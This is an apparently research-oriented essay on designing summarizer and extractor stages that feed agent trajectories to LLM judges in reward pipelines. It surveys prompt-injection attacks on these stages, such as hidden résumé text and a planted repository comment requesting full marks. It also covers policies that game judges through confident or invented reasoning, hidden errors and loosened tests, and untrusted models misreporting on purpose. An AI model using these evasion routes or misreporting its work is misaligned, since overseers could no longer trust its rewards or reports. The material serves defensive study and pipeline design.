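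Invented progress had the largest effect, raising the false positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points, while changes of style typically added 5 to 10. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 90%, is relative. GPT-4o accepted 29.2% of failed runs with their original reasoning and about 56.5% with invented progress, an increase of 27.3 points, or about 94% in relative terms. A relative increase can also look large when the starting rate is low. When the reasoning blamed the website, o4-mini's rate rose by 117%, but only from 6.4% to about 14%.

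The same study tested two working agents that differed only in their instructions about how to reason. One reported problems plainly, and the other used confident language and downplayed them. They completed nearly the same share of 50 tasks, but GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points, and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9 points.

Better prompts and more judging effort both helped, but only partly. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 on GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 on o4-mini. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o's relative increase from about 93% to 84%, and letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer lowered its relative increase from about 36% to 22%.

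These measures also made the judges reject more successful runs. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning altogether, reduced the share of successful runs they recognized by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers suggest that judges have trouble interpreting actions without the reasoning. For example, a log may show that the agent clicked a numbered element but not why.

A separate summarizer could supply this context, but the judge would have to read its account instead of the policy's reasoning, not alongside it. In one test, GPT-5-mini described every screenshot, and GPT-4o judged from those descriptions together with the agent's reasoning. Invented progress in that reasoning still raised the false positive rate by 17.5 points. All these tests used recorded runs or fixed instructions, whereas a policy in training would get feedback on every account it writes.

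### Another copy of the policy

A fresh copy of the policy can read the record without having written the reasoning, and it can understand the task as well as the policy can. But operators who don't trust the policy have the same reasons not to trust the copy, which is also likely to misread the same things. In the compaction study, the agent and the compressor were the same model, so a copy of the agent wrote all the unsupported entries, although it had no reward to gain from them.

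Min and Chen also had the compressor check its own entries for sources instead of using the separate classifier. In one of the four combinations, this raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 64.3% to 75.6%, slightly more than the classifier achieved. In the other three, the results were worse than with no check. In one of these, the share fell from 68.4% to 60.0%, while the classifier raised it to 73.7%. When the researchers repeated identical requests five times, the compressor changed its answer on 8.6% of entries and the classifier on 2.1%.

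If the summarizer is a copy of the policy that shares its current weights, each training update changes the summarizer too. A policy that learns to describe its work confidently may then write confident summaries, even if the summaries never earn a reward. Freezing the copy before training prevents this.

### A weaker trusted model or a stronger untrusted one

A separate trusted model has no stake in the policy's reward. However, operators often trust an older or smaller model more than their most capable one, and the weaker model may not understand the trajectory. If a coding agent loosens the tolerance in a test so that a wrong result passes, a weak summarizer may call the change routine cleanup. A stronger model is more likely to recognize the problem, but if it is untrusted, it might deliberately describe the change the same way.

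Some models have misreported deliberately. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents case studies of frontier models from several developers, and the behaviors include falsifying labels used to monitor AI. The case studies don't establish how often a model would misreport when summarizing another model's run.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trusted model's summaries mention 80 of every 100 serious flaws, and the stronger model's would mention 97 if it reported everything it noticed. The stronger model's summaries would still mention more flaws on average unless it hid more than about 17.5% of those it found (1 − 80/97). That threshold is high, which favors the stronger model. But the average could be misleading, because a model that misreports on purpose may hide the worst flaws.

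Tests are also more reliable for the trusted model. If it misses 20% of planted flaws, it will probably miss a similar share of real flaws of the same kind until the policy changes. An untrusted model might recognize tests and report honestly only during them. But training can still exploit the trusted model's honest mistakes, so trusting its honesty doesn't make its summaries safe to use as a reward.

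Research on monitoring offers some support for using weaker models. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that having a small model extract material for an evaluator improved detection of subtle side tasks, even when the same model was also the evaluator. *AI safety at the frontier* (2025) summarizes research in which hierarchical summarization helped weaker models detect sabotage by stronger agents, although in complex cases they ranked a sabotaged run above a clean one only about 87% of the time. In both cases, the research was about detecting hidden misbehavior and did not use the monitor's output as a reward.

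A builder may be able to use both models. The trusted model can write the summary, while the stronger model only points to steps that might show a flaw. Code then retrieves those steps from the original record and passes them to the judge along with the summary. If the stronger model hides something, the judge still has the 80 in 100 flaws that the trusted model reports, and any honest pointer adds to them. The stronger model could still distract the judge with irrelevant steps, so the builder would need to limit how many it can submit. Sauron retrieves cited evidence in a similar way, but none of the studies described here tested splitting the work between a trusted and an untrusted model like this.

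### Whether a stronger grader is safer

Two 2026 studies examined what happens when models train against graders of different strength. Both tested judges rather than summarizers, so their results apply to summarizers only by analogy.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GRPO to train two small policies on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table covers the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

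| Judge | False positive rate before training | After 100 to 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Larger judges did better within each family, but size alone predicted performance poorly across families. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong answers late in training, while the OLMo judge of the same size accepted 89%. Even the best judge's false positive rate nearly tripled. It also accepted fluent solutions from the larger policy that contained simple mistakes, including one that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

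A large advantage over the policy didn't reliably protect the judge either. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over a policy three times as large, but the smaller policy learned to fool its judge about 3.5 times sooner. Wang tested only 12 combinations of policy and judge, too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of its advantage over the policy.

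*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that when a judge rejects correct answers in one category, the model it trains can learn to refuse questions across that category. In 814 training runs, models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. One Llama model had correctly answered 12 training questions about capitals of former states, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the questions about former capitals that it had known but not trained on. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of them correctly.

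In another comparison, when only those 12 verdicts were changed by hand, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. Mistakes about individual answers hardly spread to new questions. Neither overall accuracy nor the rate of "I don't know" answers revealed the lost category.

Adding more judges didn't help, because they were uncertain about the same things. A majority vote of five judges still removed 85% of the category for one model and 95% for another. Training with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, removed none of it. A stronger judge was safer in this experiment and within each family in Wang's, although Wang's best judge was still easy to exploit.

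A summarizer could have a similar effect if it mishandled a whole category of events. If it always labeled changes made from the command line as unverified, the policy might stop using the command line even when it was the best tool. If it always left out changes to settings, the policy would have no reason to avoid harmful ones. Using several summarizers would help only if they made different mistakes.

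### Condensing the record with code

Fixed code can't deliberately misreport, and it gives the same result for the same record. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which condenses a run with code and gives the result to a single judge. A language model helps write the rules in advance by studying outputs from earlier runs. Code uses those rules to mark each step of a new run as an error, a warning or, if no rule matches, "ok".

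The code shortens structured tool results and replaces repeated text with references to its first appearance. If the record is still too long, it divides the available space among the steps. A step whose output has length ℓ_i is guaranteed a minimum of

m_i = min(ℓ_i, M)

where M is smallest for ordinary steps, larger for warnings and largest for errors. The program first shortens the longest outputs of ordinary steps down to their minimum. If that isn't enough, it shortens the warnings, and then the errors. Within a long output, it prefers passages that resemble the task and the step's input without repeating one another. It cuts off the text at the limit only if the record is still too long after all this. In the tests, the limit was 50,000 characters. The general-purpose runs averaged about 83,000 characters, and the longest had about 361,000.

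Phan and colleagues evaluated the system on 44 failed runs of general-purpose agents and 29 failed runs of a retail assistant. The rules alone found a possible failure in 56.8% and 31.0% of them. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the rates rose to 97.7% and 89.6%. The judge located 83.1% and 82.1% of the failures in the runs it flagged to within three steps of the human annotation. AgentRx, a method that makes several model calls per run, reached 45.4% and 59.2% at about six times the cost. Every run had failed, so the results don't show how often the system would flag a successful one.

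One retail case shows why the pipeline needs a judge as well as rules. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The assistant canceled the entire order, and the tool returned no error, so a rule that looks for error messages would miss the mistake. The judge identified it because the condensed record still included the conversation and the tool call.

A policy trained against this code could benefit from failures that look ordinary. If it suppressed a command's error output, the code would count the step as "ok" and shorten it first. The policy could also produce many harmless errors. If each kept at least 2,000 characters, 25 of them would fill the 50,000-character limit, and the program might then cut something important. The policy also writes the input of each step, which influences the passages that the code selects from the output. These are inferences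 from the design. Phan and colleagues tested how well the system finds faults in recorded runs, but did not test it against a policy that learns from its verdicts.

Code can also find faults that the agents themselves would not report. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues searched the raw text of 184 failed runs. In 26 of the 58 runs that used a hand-built agent team, a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. A summarizer that saw only the agents' messages and the final answer could easily attribute that answer to the agents.

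## Keeping injected text from reaching the judge

A first-stage model reads whatever the policy and outsiders wrote, so it processes injected text before the judge does. An extractor that returns one number drops almost all of its input, possibly including the injected text. But the first-stage model may also pass the injected text on to the judge, or the text may change what that model reports.

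### Four routes through the first stage

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program, and the tests still fail when the agent stops. One file in the repository contains a comment addressed to AI reviewers, with a claim that the maintainers have approved the repair and a request for full marks.

A selector that considers a file relevant copies an attacker's comment in it word for word, so the judge reads the comment unchanged. A model that writes its own text can also copy text word for word. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent designs, includes an agent in which an isolated model reads untrusted material while a fixed plan controls the actions. Injected text can't add an action to the plan, but in one version it makes the isolated model quote a set of notes in a reply, which the plan then sends.

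A summarizer may drop an injected request for full marks but keep the claim that came with it, such as "The maintainers have approved the repair." That claim contains no instruction, so ignoring instructions in the material does not protect the judge from it. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar case by planting false statements in documents that a model used to answer questions. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 81% of the time. With seven of the eight defenses tested, the rate was still 44 to 82%. The eighth lowered it to 1% but also made the system useless on clean documents.

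The comment can also change the first-stage model's behavior. If the model follows the comment and reports that the tests passed, the handoff may be a single word with no trace of the comment. The judge then receives a false report in the normal format, with nothing to indicate that it is false.

The last route is a fallback used when extraction fails. The code that Lyu and colleagues used in training sends the judge the last boxed answer in a response, or the response's final 1,000 characters if there is none. This keeps correct answers that the policy didn't box, but it also lets a policy send the judge 1,000 characters of its own text by leaving out the box. None of the junk patterns in that study contained a box, so they reached the judge unchanged.

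*HLE-Verified* (2026), which rechecks the questions in a difficult exam for AI systems, uses a narrower fallback. If there is no boxed answer, it prompts a model to extract the final numeric or declarative conclusion. This passes on less text, but a declarative conclusion can still be a sentence claiming that the answer is right.

### Attacks on extractors and summarizers

Three studies measured how often injected text steers a model that condenses documents. In all three, the researchers simulated outside attackers with attacks they had prepared in advance. None of the studies trained a policy on the results or used a second model to judge the output, so the rates apply only to the first stage.

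*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) studied a feature extractor at the job site Indeed. The extractor reads a résumé and an employer's criteria and labels each criterion from 0 (no evidence) to 4. Some real applicants had hidden instructions to AI systems in their résumés in tiny white text. The researchers wrote ten such passages with the help of a language model and inserted three copies of one passage into each test résumé.

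The 1,200 experiments combined the ten passages with five OpenAI models, twelve prompt arrangements and two output formats. Each experiment covered 50 pairs of jobs and applicants, with 485 criteria in total. An attack succeeded if it significantly reduced the share of criteria labeled 0. Attacks succeeded in 0.8% of experiments with o4-mini, 9.6% with GPT-4.1, 20.8% with o3-mini, 48.7% with GPT-4.1-nano and 52.1% with GPT-4.1-mini. These figures don't measure the share of résumés whose labels changed.

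Success also depended on the wording. A false claim that the chief executive had vetted the candidate succeeded in 46.7% of experiments, compared with 8.3% for an appeal about a charity. A builder who tests only one passage could therefore get a very misleading result.

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) had models summarize about 280 web pages, half of them clean and half with an instruction hidden in the page's code. The models received both the code and the visible text. On manual inspection, the instruction had affected the summaries of 41 of the 140 injected pages (29%) with Llama 4 Scout and 22 (16%) with Gemma 9B. One instruction made the model summarize customer reviews in the style of a pirate. A change of style is easier to notice than a false fact, and the study doesn't show how often the hidden instructions would have changed a judge's verdict.

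The researchers hid text in eight places, but it succeeded in only four: page descriptions, code comments, transparent text and hidden scripts. Sending the summarizer only the visible text would remove most of these, though transparent text may remain because some extraction programs treat it as visible.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a summarizer for security logs, which attackers' activity partly generates. The injected text sat in a field that normally identifies a visitor's browser. A retriever chose log excerpts relevant to the analyst's question, and one of five small open models summarized them. An attack counted as successful if the summary followed the injected instruction, for example by telling the analyst to report the incident to the attacker's email address. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%.

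That average covers nine very different conditions. The table gives the success rate in each, averaged over the five models.

| Logs in the collection | One injected log | Several injected logs | One log disguised as a relevant event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0%, never retrieved |
| 100 | 0%, never retrieved | 1.2% | 0% |

Each of the nine conditions had 250 runs, and two conditions account for 290 of the 362 successful attacks. Four conditions had no successes. In two of these, the retriever never selected the injected log, so the runs didn't test the summarizer. In the other two, the log reached the summarizer every time and the attack still failed.

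The high rates with 10 logs may matter for hierarchical summarization, which splits a long run into parts. Each call sees less surrounding text, so an injected passage may stand out more than it would in the whole record. Nobody has tested this on agents' trajectories.

### When an added stage filters an attack

Attacks that work on a model directly may fail if they have to pass through other stages first. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested this with seven attacks meant to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. Earlier studies had put the altered product description straight into the prompt of the generator, the model that writes the recommendations, without checking whether the description would get that far.

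Yin and colleagues built the missing stages. A retriever finds ten products by comparing their descriptions with the query, a language model reranks them and keeps five, and the generator recommends three. Qwen3-8B served as both reranker and generator. The table shows results for products that ranked tenth before the attack, averaged over two retrievers. For the middle column of figures, the researchers kept the altered product among the ten candidates even if the retriever would have dropped it.

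| Attack | Retriever still finds the product | Success with candidates fixed | Success through all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to the model | 59.3% | 43.5% | 14.7% |
| TAP (model-written text) | 88.3% | 56.7% | 40.2% |
| CORE-review (model-written text) | 92.3% | 55.0% | 46.7% |
| CORE-reason (model-written text) | 94.8% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Three methods that optimize tokens | 71 to 77% | about 1 to 2% | about 1 to 2% |

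The retriever filtered out many of the fixed instructions because they made the description less similar to the query. But it ranked CORE-reason higher, because that method repeats the query several times. The token-based methods almost always failed even when the set of candidates was fixed, so the retriever explains little of their failure.

In tests with fixed candidates, adding the reranker raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because the reranker also responded to the injected text and moved the product up the list. Cutting the list from ten products to five lowered the rate by only 4.6 points. These results come from one model and one collection of products, so the effect sizes may not carry over to judging.

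The mechanism probably carries over. A stage can filter out an attack if it selects for a quality that the injected text damages. The stage helps the attack if it obeys the injected text or rewards a quality that the text can imitate. For example, an evidence selector that looks for passages resembling a rubric criterion may favor injected text that repeats the criterion's wording, which a policy can often guess from the task.

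A simple formula shows when a first stage reduces the risk. Let b be the probability that an attack succeeds on a judge that reads everything. Let f be the probability that it makes the first-stage model write a false handoff that the judge accepts. If that doesn't happen, let k be the probability that the injected text survives into the handoff. With the first stage in place, the attack succeeds with probability

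f + (1 − f)kb

Suppose b is 30% and k is 20%. If f is 5%, the first stage cuts the attack's success rate from 30% to about 11%. If f is 30%, the rate rises to about 34%. The two arrangements are equally safe when f is about 26%, and a cheap extractor in front of a strong judge can easily have a higher f than that. The formula also assumes that injected text is as effective on the judge in a short handoff as in the full record, but the log study suggests that a short handoff could make it more effective.

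A detector for injected text is also an added stage. Yin and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, a small detection model, which detected the fixed instructions well but missed almost all the CORE attacks. After training on examples from 104 queries, it detected all seven types of attack, with an average F1 score of 96.9% when half of the documents were clean. When about nine in ten were clean, 29% of the documents it flagged were false alarms.

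Those attacks didn't adapt to the detector. Geng and colleagues used a language model to rewrite injected text after each failure, making it less conspicuous if a defense had blocked it and more forceful if the target model had ignored it. One defense, which removes suspicious passages from the input, limited a standard attack to a 4% success rate across 13 datasets, but the adaptive attack reached 86%. On summaries of government reports, the rates were 3% and 100%. A policy in training usually gets less specific feedback than this attacker, but it gets a reward for every output and may produce many thousands. Low success rates for fixed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a pipeline will resist injection when it supplies training rewards.

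### Replacing free text with a value and a location

A typed field accepts only one kind of content, such as a whole number, a date or a choice from a short list. It has no room for a persuasive sentence, so it can't pass one to the judge, either verbatim or paraphrased. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that interpret images, shows why this can help in training. In pilot experiments, after more than 500 training iterations, a policy answered counting questions by saying only that the answer was a correct number within some range, and some of the language models that provided the reward accepted this. A field for a single whole number can't hold such an answer, although the extractor could still fill it with a guess.

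In the example with the failing tests, a builder might start with a free-text field called "test results". The first-stage model writes, "The repair is complete, and the maintainers have confirmed that it works." The judge has no test output to compare this with, so it passes the run.

The builder replaces the field with three others: the number of failed tests, the step in the record that shows it, and the line within that step. The first-stage model now returns 3, step 41 and line 212. Code opens step 41, confirms that the number on line 212 is 3, and fails the run because the permitted number of failures is 0. The claim about the maintainers never reaches a judge, because none of the fields can hold it.

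The new fields can still contain a misleading answer. Suppose the agent also ran the tests at step 12 and none failed, but a later edit broke the program. If the comment leads the first-stage model to report 0 failures and cite the matching line in step 12, the number and location are both genuine, but the result is out of date. Code can prevent this by accepting only a test run that started after the last edit. The agent could also print a line that looks like a test result, so the code should check which command produced the output and confirm that the agent didn't change the tests.

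A schema, which specifies the fields and their types, can't on its own stop injected text from changing the values in those fields. AI providers can enforce a schema with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format. This guarantees that the number of failed tests is a number, but it could still be 0 when three tests failed. Every experiment in the résumé study used an enforced schema with labels from 0 to 4, and injected text still changed the labels.

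*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data into complex schemas, found that accuracy can fall when a provider enforces the output format. A model that has trouble with one part of a schema can normally skip it or leave it empty, but strict enforcement may remove that option. Every field should therefore allow an explicit "not found".

### Checking quotations against the source

For some criteria, such as whether an apology to a customer was adequate, the judge has to read the text itself. The builder can require the first-stage model to quote the record instead of describing it, and use code to check each quotation against the record.

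*Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model asks questions about a student's essay. The model can attach an excerpt to each question or leave the excerpt empty. The server silently drops any excerpt that doesn't appear in the essay character for character.

In a judging pipeline, silently dropping a bad quotation could hide evidence of a failure from the judge. Dropping one does little harm in a writing tool, where the student only loses some highlighting. The pipeline's code should report the failed check and ask for the quotation again. If the second attempt also fails, the code should tell the judge that evidence is missing.

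An exact match proves only that the words occur in the record. If the agent wrote "I cannot confirm that all tests passed", the excerpt "all tests passed" still matches. Requiring whole sentences prevents this trick, and including the neighboring sentences helps with others. The same words may occur in both a tool's output and the agent's message, so the code needs to check the location as well as the wording.

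Requiring exact quotation does not stop injected text from reaching the judge verbatim. The comment about the maintainers is in the repository, so it passes the check, and the judge receives it more faithfully than it would in a summary. A builder should therefore use checked quotations only where typed fields are not enough, and keep them short and few.

### Isolating the first-stage model

A first-stage model that can send messages or edit files could do damage if it followed injected text, so the builder should give it only the tools its task requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter separation. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text, finds a value such as an email address, and stores it in a variable. A privileged model decides what to do with the variable but never reads its contents, so any instructions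 inside can't affect the privileged model.

A judging pipeline can copy this design when code compares the extracted value with a known answer, since no second model needs to read the value. The design doesn't protect a judge that has to assess an explanation, because that judge must read the untrusted text.

Isolation also leaves the returned value open to attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains this for CaMeL, an agent system based on the same separation. Injected text can't pass instructions through the quarantined model to the model that plans actions, but it can change the value the quarantined model returns. CaMeL relies on separate rules to block dangerous uses of that value, whereas in a judging pipeline the wrong value is already enough to earn the reward.

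The first-stage model also shouldn't be told how the reward works, just as the extractor in the system by Yu and colleagues isn't given the target value. Its prompt can ask for the number of failed tests without giving the pass mark or saying that the answer will affect a score. If injected text then asks for whatever answer earns the most credit, the model has less information about which answer that is. This helps most when the desired value is hard to guess, and less with a count of failed tests, where zero is obviously better than three.

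A builder can limit the damage further by using a separate call for each file or web page. An injected comment in one file then can't change what the model extracts from another, unless a later call merges the results and passes the comment along. But each call may lack the context it needs to interpret its file or page.

### Rejecting a response when extraction fails

The safest response to a failed extraction is to give no credit and send nothing to the judge. The gold check that Lyu and colleagues used does this, so it rejects correct answers that lack a box. In training, a policy can learn to avoid that penalty by following the format, whereas the 1,000-character fallback removes the need to follow it.

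The builder should first rule out a fault in the extractor. One retry is reasonable if the call timed out or returned invalid output. The retry must use the same restrictions, because a looser schema would give the policy another fallback to exploit. Allowing many retries would also give a policy that can cause failures more chances to get an extraction that favors it.

Rejection lets outsiders make good work fail. A web page owner might add text that makes the extractor return "not found", and every agent that read the page would lose its reward. Excluding such runs from training avoids punishing the policy for someone else's text, but it gives the policy an incentive to visit the page when its work is going badly. A builder who excludes these runs should track how often this happens and which pages cause it. An increase during training would suggest the policy has found a way to avoid penalties.

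### Labels that show who wrote each passage

A judge could discount the comment about the maintainers if its input showed that the comment came from a file and not from the test software. Each passage can therefore carry a label showing whether it originated with the user, the policy, a tool or an outsider.

The résumé study tested a basic version of this by wrapping the résumé and job description in tags that marked them as untrusted. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the extractor received these documents as the output of a tool. Each figure covers 50 experiments. For the right-hand column, the output format also included a true-or-false field where the model had to state whether the résumé contained an attempt at manipulation.

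| Protection | Standard format | With detection field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 34% |
| Tags only | 48% | 30% |
| Tags, with an explanation that the text is not an instruction | 30% | 14% |
| Tags, with a warning that the résumé contains an attack | 22% | 12% |
| The same warning directly before and after the documents | 12% | 12% |

Tags made little difference unless the model was also told what they meant. The strongest warning, which claimed that every résumé contained an attack whether or not it did, worked best close to the untrusted text. When the documents arrived in a user's message, this warning reduced the attack success rate to 4%, and the only successful attacks were on GPT-4.1-nano. Akdemir and Levy saw no harm from this claim except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer, but they didn't measure how it affected the overall quality of the labels.

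An attacker can also imitate a label. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, describes injected text that imitates the end of a web page so that the model mistakes what follows for trusted instructions. Code should therefore assign each passage's label from the record of who produced it, and store the label separately from the text. If the judge's prompt has to show labels as tags, the code should remove or alter anything in the passage that resembles a tag.

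Summaries make labels harder to maintain, because one sentence may combine a tool's output with a claim by the policy. CaMeL faces a related problem with values that pass through several steps, and it tracks permissions for every value. A summarizing pipeline that lists each sentence's sources could give the sentence the label of its least trusted source. A sentence based on both test output and the repository comment would then count as an outsider's claim. This may understate good evidence, but it prevents the comment from being labeled as test output.

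Even with a correct label, the judge can't tell whether a passage is true. In a research task, almost all the evidence comes from outsiders, so the judge can't reject a passage just because an outsider wrote it. It has to compare sources, and it may still accept a false statement that looks like ordinary evidence, as most of the defended systems did in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

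## Finding out what the first stage leaves out

Unlike injected text, an omission leaves nothing in the handoff for a judge or a detector to notice. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that every statement in a summary can be correct while the summary omits a decision, quantity or condition that changes the meaning. A judge that reads only the handoff can't recover the missing fact, however capable it is.

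Even a judge that also has the source tends to overlook omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it. Each flawed note contained one error and was paired with a correct version. When the error was something added or altered, eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50 to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

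### Four causes of omission

Suppose an agent has to move 50,000 customer records to a new database, and 300 of them fail to convert. The judge could miss the failure in four ways.

The agent may never record the failure, for example because it ran the conversion with error messages switched off. It may record the failure where the first stage rarely looks, such as a log file in a subfolder. A selector that forwards only the few most relevant items will probably skip that file. The agent may also bury the failure in the middle of 20,000 lines of routine output. Or it may report the failure plainly in its last message, and the summarizer may leave it out without being told to.

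The policy's own behavior produces the first three causes, so training can reinforce them directly. The policy can exploit the fourth only if the first stage regularly drops the same kind of fact.

In the earlier invented example of 100 wrong outputs, the first stage initially passed on 80 of the flaws, and the pipeline accepted 24 of the outputs. After training moved flaws to places where the first stage passed on only 40, the pipeline accepted 62. Only 2 of those 62 were the judge's mistakes, so a better judge would hardly help. A better first stage might not be enough either. If 20 of the 60 lost flaws never entered the record, a first stage that forwarded everything in the record would pass on 80 flaws, and the pipeline would still accept 24 wrong outputs.

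### What summarizers drop

Omission is an old problem in summarization. *FABLES* (2024) found that every model it tested left key information out of book summaries, and *ARC* (2025) found incomplete coverage of the main arguments in long documents such as legal opinions. More recent studies of summaries written for context compaction measure how omission varies with length and position. They track the user's instructions, not unfavorable facts about the agent's work, but missing instructions also matter because a judge can't detect a violation of a rule it never received.

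Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026) inserted instructions into long conversations and agent records, then checked whether the summaries kept them. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. For records of tool-using agents, retention reached about 90% when the input was 10,000 tokens, and fell as the input grew toward 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so ten times as much material had to fit into the same space.

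The evidence on position is mixed. Most of the summarizers kept an instruction more often when it came near the end of the input, close to the request for a summary. This pattern didn't hold for the records of tool-using agents, which most resemble the material in a judging pipeline. An older study, *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), found that models used the beginning and end of their input and largely ignored the middle. Builders therefore can't assume any position is safe and have to test the first-stage model they use.

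The kind of instruction also affects whether a summary keeps it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The prompt included an explicit instruction to list lasting constraints, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The tenth left out 1.93, because each later summary built on one that had already lost some. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

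Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. A judge relying on such a summary could confirm that a feature works but miss that the agent edited a file the user had told it not to touch.

This loss is fairly easy to prevent. Code can copy the user's messages into the judge's input unchanged. If they are too long, a separate extractor can read only those messages and list the constraints. Wang and colleagues built such an extractor from a small model, and it kept 90 to 95% of the constraints. Facts about what the agent did are harder to protect, because they can be anywhere in the record.

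### Paired discrimination

To measure how many faults a pipeline misses, a builder needs runs with known faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, created such runs in a simulated customer-support desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. It must then refund the authorized amount or pass the case on, and reply to the customer. A fixed script does all this correctly. A second program makes one edit at a known step and replays the run, so the tool outputs still come from the environment. The environment doesn't enforce the procedure, so it issues a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility.

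Of the resulting 400 runs, 100 are correct and 300 contain a fault, with 50 runs for each of six fault types. The labels are exact because the program inserted each fault, so its type and location are known. Mohammadi then gave the runs to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in two roles. In one, it judged the final reply after reading only that reply and the customer's request. In the other, it read the whole run and was told to check each step. The table shows how often it flagged a run as faulty.

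| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Flagged from the reply only | Flagged when checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 96% |
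| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (correct runs) | n/a | 33% | 0% |

When the model sees only the reply, it can't detect the first four types of fault, because they don't change the reply. It received the same text for a faulty run as for the correct run it came from, and flagged both equally often. It appeared to catch 34 to 76% of these faults because it reacted to the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the apparent catch rate for these faults fell to between 20 and 26%.

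Paired discrimination corrects for this. It is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their originals flagged)

For the invented promises, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty runs and 17 of the 50 originals. Its paired discrimination is therefore 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16, much lower than its 50% catch rate suggests. It scored zero on the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged. The model that checked each step scored the maximum of 1.00 on all four, because it flagged every fault and none of the originals. A judge that flags nearly everything also scores close to zero. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its catch rate was 99% but its paired discrimination was about −0.01.

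The two roles differed in both their instructions and what the model could read, so Mohammadi later tested these separately. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four types was 0.69. Without the steps, it stayed at about zero even when the instructions told the model to check each step. The model therefore needed both the steps and instructions to check them.

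Even when the model checked the steps, it usually missed promises invented in the final reply. Of the four wordings tested, it flagged the apology voucher all 8 times, but the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run it missed, the reply claimed that the agent had canceled a subscription, although nothing else in the run mentioned one. The model confirmed each of the six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A builder should therefore compare the final reply with the record in a separate check.

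Even with no false alarms in 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, almost half of the flags would be wrong if only 5% of runs were faulty. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. When the Qwen model acted as the agent in 60 runs, a rule-based checker found 13 that had stopped early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. All of these results come from small models on one simulated support desk, and no policy was being trained.

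### Following planted faults to the handoff

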